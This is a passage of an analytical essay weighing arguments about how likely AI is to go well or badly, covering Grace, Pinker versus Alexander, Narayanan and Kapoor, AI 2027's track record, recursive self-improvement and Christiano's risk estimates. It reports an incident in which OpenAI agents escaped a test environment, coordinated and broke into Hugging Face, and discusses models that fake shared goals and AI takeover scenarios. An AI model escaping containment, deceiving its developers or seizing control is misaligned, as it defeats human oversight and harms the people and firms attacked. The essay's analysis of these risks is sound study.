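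In the other, decentralised pathway, many separate groups build technology that protects people, such as systems that detect outbreaks early or software that is hard to hack, so that no single company, government or AI can dominate the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for words such as defensive and decentralised. The approach depends on defence keeping up with attack. Barak thought this likely for cyberattacks and was unsure about biological weapons.

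Foresight presents both pathways as futures that people could choose, without claiming that they will. Tool AI in particular looks less likely than it did in 2025, since the leading companies now sell agents and compete to make them more independent. The scenarios still help an optimist answer the objection that getting the benefits of AI requires building the most dangerous kind of system.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), this time to write about what could go wrong. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. He answers that the geniuses might have aims of their own, help someone commit mass murder or seize power, or put huge numbers of people out of work, and that such rapid change might do damage nobody foresaw.

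Amodei disagrees both with those who think AI will simply do what its makers trained it to do and with those who think it is bound to seek power. He thinks the second group relies on tidy theories about goals, while real models are messier and pick up many human-like characters from the text they learn from. One of those characters could turn out to be dangerous. He concludes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. *Machines of Loving Grace* makes no such claim about likelihood, but this one is conditional and he gives no number. Amodei and Altman both run companies that sell AI, so their confidence that the technology can be made safe deserves some extra scrutiny.

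### Why training might produce a decent AI

The more direct argument for good odds is that training works better than the pessimists think. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects reasons to doubt the standard argument for AI catastrophe. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, presents them as gaps that someone may be able to fill, which makes her more careful than most optimists.

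Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. He argued that an AI whose designers listed everything people care about except boredom might fill the future with the same perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose, a mistake that programs trained on large numbers of photographs don't make. Similarly, an AI that learns values from a huge amount of human writing and behaviour might get some of them slightly wrong, but it would be unlikely to miss one completely.

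An AI whose values differ slightly from ours may still lead to good outcomes. People already disagree about values, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe when someone with somewhat different values influences the future. Grace therefore asks whether the gap between an AI's goals and human goals, which she calls *d*, is small enough. More training data should shrink *d*. She says she can't describe any small difference in values that would be a disaster, and asks whether it would be a moral catastrophe if an AI cared a bit too much about satisfaction and a bit too little about joy.

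The weakness in the comparison with faces is that anyone can see when a nose is missing, whereas a model's motives are hard to see. Grace accepts this. She says that if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything, and *d* could be huge. Her argument that *d* is small assumes that training does not produce such a system.

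Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, went much further in a 2023 debate, saying that alignment was "basically solved". The debate covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Pope's opponent, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, replied in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* that an observer on Earth a million years ago would have seen fish swim and beavers build dams, and would never have guessed that a species would reach the moon. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from a system's current abilities, but it is not a reason to expect a more able system to be less friendly. The events of 2026 are a bigger problem for Pope, because it is hard to call alignment solved after a company's own agents hacked their way out of a test.

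Grace also questions whether AI will pursue goals in the way pessimists fear. Their argument works best for what economists call a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action best serves a single set of preferences. Almost any such system would try to gain more resources. But a machine can reliably achieve something without being a utility maximiser. Grace imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a vast number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would never look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, because nothing in it searches for them.

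Companies also have a reason to prefer the milder kind. Employers usually want staff who follow rules over those who advance the firm's interests in unexpected ways, and a customer whose AI agent causes chaos will look for another supplier. Grace adds that buyers will still accept more risk than is good for society, since some of the damage falls on other people. She also points out that conquest is worth the effort only for goals that reach far into the future. A player who cares only about winning the current chess game, for example, has no reason to raise money for chess lessons.

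In 2022 Grace sketched a possible world in which customers mostly wanted programs that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, but customers turned out to want agents as well. She also sketched systems that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, with no wider ambitions, and this fits the present better. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they still did serious harm.

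A third argument is that developers correct faults after release, because millions of people use each new model and complain when it misbehaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they told it. Developers have carried such lessons from one model to the next over many generations. This record is good evidence about faults that users notice and developers can still correct, but weaker evidence about faults that a model hides. Later sections cover experiments on hidden faults.

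### What might stop an AI that goes wrong

Even if some AI systems turn out badly, others might keep them in check. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker with a large following on X, makes the boldest version of this argument. He expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet when Liron Shapira asked him for his p(doom) by 2050, he said 0%, or 5% at the high end, and later settled on "literally zero".

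Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game. Many companies and countries have powerful systems, so no single system can take control of the future. Somebody also has to agree to pay for every data centre. Self-improvement doesn't remove that constraint, because the improved AI still needs more chips and buildings, and construction takes time. He compares the pessimists' story to a perpetual motion machine, which runs without a power source.

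His point about money is a good argument against a takeover over a weekend, but a much weaker one against a slow takeover. An AI that earns money can pay for its own data centres, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* it does so with the full support of its customers and the government. Competition also checks a bad system only if the other systems differ from it and oppose it. In the Hugging Face attack, large numbers of agents left their closed test environment and coordinated with one another. Rival companies' models may be more independent than those agents were, but the companies train them on much the same data and with similar methods, so the same flaw could appear in all of them.

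Narayanan's p(doom) of zero also depends on what he counts as doom. He gives a 5% chance that people will have given up all human bodies for silicon ones by 2050, and he accepts that every biological creature might die. He evidently doesn't regard that as the end of humanity if people continue in another form. Someone who does could accept all his predictions and report a p(doom) of 5%.

A forecast of zero has a further problem under any definition of doom. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by how strongly the new evidence favours one possibility over the other. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 and then sees evidence a thousand times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't should move to about 1%, but someone who starts at zero has to stay there whatever the evidence. Shapira asked Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking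 than the Hugging Face attack could change his mind. Narayanan said he already expected much crazier things and still ruled out the death of all humans. Shapira considers this forecast outside the "sane zone".

Narayanan also said that more than four billion people and all economists agree with him. Many of those four billion have presumably never thought about the question. As for economists, Shapira's list of past episodes includes a debate with Noah Smith, described there as a top economist with a p(doom) of 0.1%. That is very low but not zero, so evidence could change it.

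Optimists who argue that the physical world will slow AI's harms have to accept that it will slow the benefits too. If an AI can't do much harm until someone builds factories and runs experiments, it can't cure cancer until then either. The limits may even slow good uses more, because a new drug has to be safe in millions of people and get past a regulator, while a pathogen released to kill them faces no such test. This objection doesn't undermine Amodei's estimate, because he already reduced his speed-up to ten times to allow for the limits. But it would be inconsistent to expect a much faster medical revolution and also rely on slow construction for protection.

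### Pinker against Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued about AI catastrophe in a series of open letters. Pinker had already expressed scepticism about it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and don't help anyone learn what is true. He repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", giving as his main example the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything, including people, to do it.

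One of Pinker's main objections is that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The writer Richard Hanania makes a related argument that intelligence has diminishing returns, with each extra bit achieving less than the last. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania credits an email exchange with Pinker for helping to shape his thinking.

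Alexander answered in an open letter of his own that he needs only the much simpler claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans, since a snake is long but thin and a bubble has a large surface but almost no volume. The word "bigger" is vague when comparing a tall thin person with a short fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than a person in any sense of the word.

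Alexander also cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. Studies of rats, primates and birds have found something similar. He concedes that today's models are much better at some things than others, but he expects continued improvement to carry them past people even at what they do worst.

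Alexander also points to Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that the models of the day couldn't add two trophies and one trophy. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

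Alexander is right about capability, and the trend has supported him at every step, but capability alone doesn't imply catastrophe. The 80% figure comes from existing tests, which consist mostly of questions with known answers. Pinker's remark about experiments concerns a different kind of task, and comparing people with cruise ships doesn't address it. An AI that beat every scientist on every exam would still have to test a new drug to learn whether it worked. How much the need for experiments protects people depends on what the AI is trying to do. Hacking and persuasion need few new discoveries, but designing an unfamiliar weapon might need many.

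Pinker also thinks that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate and assume that an AI would fanatically pursue one goal, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He has made this argument for years. In the comments on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers who admired his books were dismayed to find him still talking about an AI's "alpha-male lust for domination". They replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, the usual name for Yudkowsky and Soares's point that power helps with nearly any goal.

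The pessimists' argument doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate. Pinker's point about fanaticism is stronger, and Grace's house-tidying robot illustrates it better than anything about alpha males. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue a goal consistently and search widely for ways to achieve it. An AI that pursues goals less consistently and acts partly from habit may seek power only in certain situations, or not at all.

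Pinker and Alexander are closer on the overall odds than their tone suggests. In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, which makes survival two to four times as likely as extinction. Pinker also mocks the scenario's date, noting that 2027, its most likely year, was about six weeks away when he wrote. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

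Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins awards Pinker a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". The criticism is partly fair, because nobody can justify the difference between 25% and 30% here. But calling something "preposterous" is also a judgement of probability, and it is harder to check because it has no number.

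Pinker's best argument about the odds may be an older one. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted, he complained that pessimists build long chains of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps does give a small number, as the reviewer's 2.6% showed. Pessimists can answer that a good future also requires several things to go right, since it has to avoid every one of several disasters.

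### Whether past technology is a guide

Much of this optimism rests on the belief that people have often predicted disaster from new technologies, and that humanity has survived them all and usually ended up better off. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts AI extinction in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow and calls it a "made-up risk" popularized by films. He considers biological and nuclear war the real risks. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, his interviewer, Mounk, mentions the suggestion that AI might pick up ideas about how to behave from such films and novels, because they are in its training data, which could make the fear slightly more realistic.

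In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) replied to the historical argument when Pinker's book came out. He says that many past predictions have been wrong, but that this can't be a reason to dismiss every worry. He adds that even someone who thinks the risk from AI is small should want to spend a modest amount on reducing it.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it consists of failures that left people alive to learn from them. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air, killing everyone aboard. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later designers avoided it. Flying became very safe as people learned from many accidents like these. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

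Humanity's record of surviving new technologies is limited evidence about AI. If humanity had introduced 200 major technologies, each with a 1% chance of ending it, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Survival is therefore some evidence that the average risk has been below 1%. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to look back on the record if any of the technologies had been fatal. The average risk from technologies such as printing, railways and antibiotics is also a poor guide to the risk from one that can make plans and help build its successor. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and humanity has survived decades with them partly through luck and partly through good management.

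Optimists can make the complaint about evidence against pessimists too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that no observation could ever refute the pessimists. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. Their objection is reasonable against the claim that an AI will behave perfectly until the day it can win, because every year of good behaviour fits that claim. It is less fair to the rest of the pessimists' case, because people can now measure whether models deceive their testers more or less as they become more capable. Optimists who expect faults to get smaller with each generation are also making a prediction that could fail.

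## The case that AI will change the world slowly, and the evidence on speed

Amodei's hopes for medicine and the disaster in *AI 2027* both depend on AI transforming the world within a few years of becoming powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, because even if AI keeps improving, better models will be slow to affect people's lives. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that its effects will be small.

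### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They divide adoption into people learning to use a product and institutions changing to make room for it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. People then start making simple apps with the editor, and much later everyone might have software tailored to them.

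Each stage has its own limits on speed, and institutional change is the hardest to speed up because many people have to act together. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around it, which took decades. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they were puzzled when readers turned to their essay after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Their view doesn't predict weak models, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. This is consistent, but benchmark results can't refute it. Barnett and colleagues complain that pessimists' claims are unfalsifiable, and the same complaint would apply here if economists couldn't measure how quickly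 firms and governments change.

People who expect rapid adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues report that these people also argue that a sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own use. A firm has to reorganise around today's software, but an AI that learned on the job like a new employee could fit into the firm as it is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. An AI could draft a new aviation law in seconds, but a legislature would still have to pass it.

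*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because AI helps to build its successors, and we can't learn from the history of electricity how much difference that makes.

### Why a smarter AI might not take control

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would beat humanity as surely as a chess program beats a person. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where enormous calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They also reject the idea that biology fixes human ability, because better tools, including AI, make people more capable. They would therefore compare an AI with a trained team using AI rather than with an unaided person.

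Narayanan and Kapoor have made two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that it won't do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the available information sets the limit. They think that once a good team has made full use of the polls, most of what remains is unpredictable. Persuasion matters more for whether people can keep control of AI, because an AI that could talk officials into anything would need few other abilities to take control.

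Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim that control isn't hard, because OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was careless engineering, which companies can fix, but OpenAI is one of the most advanced AI companies in the world.

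They acknowledge that their safety argument is separate from their economic one, so a reader can accept that firms will adopt AI slowly and still doubt that people will control it.

### Misuse, resilience and the harms they expect

Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect people from criminals who use it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new model immediately, without retraining staff or consulting a regulator. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government powers over what companies release.

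Their case against such powers starts with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could limit, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally good bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and a determined rival can match the best models within months. A government trying to contain dangerous abilities would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then paid access to the others, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Those restrictions would still depend on a single barrier, which a cheaper way of training models could break.

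Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. For years, free programs that bombard software with strange inputs have found more security flaws than any unaided person could. Defenders gained from this because they know their own systems better than intruders do. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest guarding against biological attacks by tracking dangerous materials as well as by the DNA screening that Barak favours. They don't expect a painless transition. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are badly exposed now, as leading shopping sites were in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring them down.

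But resilience also has to spread. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for its patients may take as long to adopt it for its defences, and attackers won't wait that long. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many agencies and firms to work together and that the American government is bad at this. So their reassurance about misuse depends on the kind of institution they elsewhere describe as slow to change.

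They therefore oppose both the hopeful and the disastrous stories of superintelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them rejecting the idea that AI is itself an agent determining its future. They think most of what happens, good or bad, depends on how people decide to use AI, and that this gives people time to prevent harm but also delays the benefits. They describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription.

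Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of harm, much of it unforeseen, as happened with cars and social media. Few people predicted how many users would form relationships with chatbots, or that flattering chatbots might feed some users' delusions. Many people predicted that AI would swing elections, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this hadn't happened. They note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has accepted.

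### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which he co-wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor.

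They define strong AGI as an AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper, including learning and adapting to new situations. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until something close to that exists. Until then, automating one part of a job or research project will leave the other parts as bottlenecks, so progress will speed up only moderately. They agree that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

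They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% on a test of operating a computer is compatible with both possibilities. The score is high, but a system that gets about one booking in ten wrong would be too unreliable for most customers.

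The six writers agreed that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team only narrowly agreed, since Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. In April 2025 their medians had been earlier, at 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. The six also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. An OpenAI model's refutation of a geometry conjecture makes that look doubtful, although mathematical proofs, unlike much of science, don't require laboratory work.

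On policy, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They want independent audits and whistleblower protections. They also think that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade, and they think failure is more likely if AI starts to improve itself without human researchers. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be wrong altogether rather than slightly. The joint article contains no equally clear test of the *AI 2027* team's view, but its argument implies one. The scenario's central mechanism would have failed if companies completely automated AI research and progress still didn't accelerate much.

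An uneventful 2027 would therefore refute neither side. Better evidence would show whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and how soon firms change what they do when AI gains new abilities.

### How closely reality has followed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026 the team concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of its predictions were too fast and others too slow:

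| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop them from dominating. A plain average gives 75%. Later in 2026 the team raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%, but it had also dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so part of the increase comes from that change. The team also admitted that the story was clearly wrong to have China's government merge its AI efforts in mid-2026, since there was no sign of this.

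At 65% of the predicted speed, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team pushed this back by about another year because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. This extrapolation is seriously limited because, as the joint article shows, the other camp expected much the same for 2025 and 2026. A good grade on those years is therefore weak evidence for the intelligence explosion predicted to follow.

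The team's score was only 17% for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies, the factor that matters most for an intelligence explosion. A reply on the website Second Thoughts explains that the score is low mainly because the team lowered its estimate of the starting point, and that AI's help grew faster than the score suggests. In a comment on its own site, the AI Futures Project (2026) calls the grading arguably too harsh for this reason. The correction is fair, but it also means that the scenario overestimated the initial speed-up.

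A survey of forecasters, analysed by Epoch AI, the *AI 2027* team and the group that ran the survey, had similarly mixed results. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. If adoption were the main bottleneck, one might expect the reverse, with abilities running ahead of forecasts and revenue lagging. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that revenue measures what customers pay, and that those customers may not yet have gained anything from the AI they bought.

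### What the capability trends measure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, or 80% of the time. The *AI 2027* team found that the 80% horizon had grown almost exactly as fast as its forecasting model implied. But the team had also published a graph that mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the measured growth was a third slower than that curve.

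In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher expected the 50% horizon to double about every 170 days and to reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. He thought the measure would mean little once models could reliably do a month's work, and he doubted anyone would have good tests for such long tasks. Building those tests requires paying experts to spend weeks on each problem.

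By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was beating researchers given 40 hours on certain optimisation problems. Redwood's curve wouldn't reach 40-hour tasks until mid-2027, but these problems had a score to maximise, which suits AI well. The most capable models still failed most of the complex debugging problems in similar tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that even a perfect score doesn't show that a tool is useful at work. Their opponents accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but disagree about its size.

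### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, would be the best evidence against the slow view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) set off a wide discussion of this process. According to the company's main figures, reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding tool appeared, and each person produces eight times as much code.

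These figures show that programming has changed, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it. Estimates of the overall benefit are lower and less certain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, whereas technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In METR's controlled trial of tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Tools have improved since, but the trial is a good reason to be wary of self-reported gains.

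Other evidence is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and models, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, but companies don't usually divert scarce chips to tools their own staff find useless.

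Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself only if three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
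- The benefit of better algorithms is about 6.5, because multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
- The growth in research effort for each extra point is unknown.

The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in engineers' speed per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If it now makes them four times as fast, each point has added about 9%, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

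That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises the first quantity to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9%. But if research effort is now growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's help was increasing, so the latest models may add more per point.

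An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI almost eliminates the computing needed for one of them. The total falls by only about half, and further gains in that process save almost nothing. Shortages of chips or data could also stop an acceleration, as could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

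Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calculation a loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is the right reading of the evidence so far, which counts against claims that an explosion has begun but only mildly supports the view that one is far off.

### What firms have done with AI

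People have adopted AI much faster than firms have changed. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023, and AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households.

Yet the effects on business are still hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Firms that have seen no productivity gain from AI are unlikely to have made much extra profit from it.

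Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, since an employee can open a chatbot in a minute but a firm needs years to reorganise its work. The other side would also expect it at this stage. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures, and the *AI 2027* team agrees that AI is a normal technology for now. The survey also covers years when models were much weaker than the agents of late 2026. It is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would already have replaced much of the workforce, but neither camp made that prediction.

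### Why speed doesn't settle whether the outcome is good

Rapid progress has some obvious dangers. Cunningham and colleagues note that workers suffer more from economic change when it comes quickly, and that laws and regulators fall behind. A company with a small lead could become far more powerful than its rivals, and developers would have less time to find out whether a new system was safe. But faster progress would also bring treatments sooner to people who would otherwise die waiting. Slow change leaves time to correct mistakes, though governments may not use it, and gradual disempowerment could still happen over decades.

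The order in which fields speed up may matter more than the average pace. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and later in messier fields. Hacking is in the first group, because an intruder knows at once whether a break-in worked, while most of medicine is in the second, because clinical trials take so long. AI could therefore become much better at attacking computer networks before it does much for health, even if the economy as a whole changes as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

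## The claim that good and bad outcomes are about equally likely

The arguments for disaster, for great benefits and for slow change all have some force, so a reader might conclude that good and bad outcomes are about equally likely. Some people reach that conclusion by estimating the separate risks and adding them up to a total near 50%. Others say 50% because they have no idea what will happen. Still others have mostly read scenarios with one good ending and one bad one, such as *AI 2027*, and have come to think the odds are even.

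Most of the figures in the public debate are below 50%, but those listed by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) in *We're all going to die?* are estimates of the chance that humanity will be destroyed. The figures going around in September 2026 included 10% from an Anthropic researcher, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Gunitsky considers all of these extremely high. Many bad outcomes leave people alive, so someone could accept Amodei's figure and still think good and bad outcomes are about equally likely.

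### Adding up separate risks

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published a set of probabilities that comes close to even odds. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The total has three parts:

- 22% for an AI takeover. For 15 of those points, the systems that people build take over. For the other 7 they don't, but they build smarter AI that does.
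- 9% for the death of most people in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorist attack, as a result of AI or of the rapid change that follows it.
- 15% for any other lasting failure in that period, such as a permanent dystopia, an unwise commitment that nobody can undo, or people driving themselves crazy.

The parts don't overlap, so he can add them. But if "bad" means that most people die, he puts the chance at only 20%. That is the 9% for other mass deaths plus 11 of the 22 points for takeover, the share in which, by his estimate, most people die within ten years. He thinks many people could survive a takeover because AI systems might care about them at least a little. The odds of avoiding a bad outcome therefore fall from 4 to 1 to nearly 1 to 1 when the definition widens, even though his forecasts of events are the same.

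Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that his figures were good to about half a significant figure. Only the 15% related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. His 46% is a considered judgement that the odds are roughly even, but it is too imprecise to show that a good outcome is slightly more likely than a bad one.

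Christiano's estimate also depends partly on a guess about how hard people will try to prevent disaster. When asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, he raised the 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent. Someone who agrees with him about the technology but expects governments and companies to do less than he assumed should therefore estimate well above 46%.

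The remaining 54% covers everything short of irreversible ruin, so it is not the chance of a good future. A critic of the split between "good" and "irreversibly bad" futures gives the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. People seem to become slightly more agreeable with age, so the dictator might relent after some thousands of years, and humanity could still have a wonderful future. Few people would call those thousands of years a good outcome, even though they wouldn't be irreversible.

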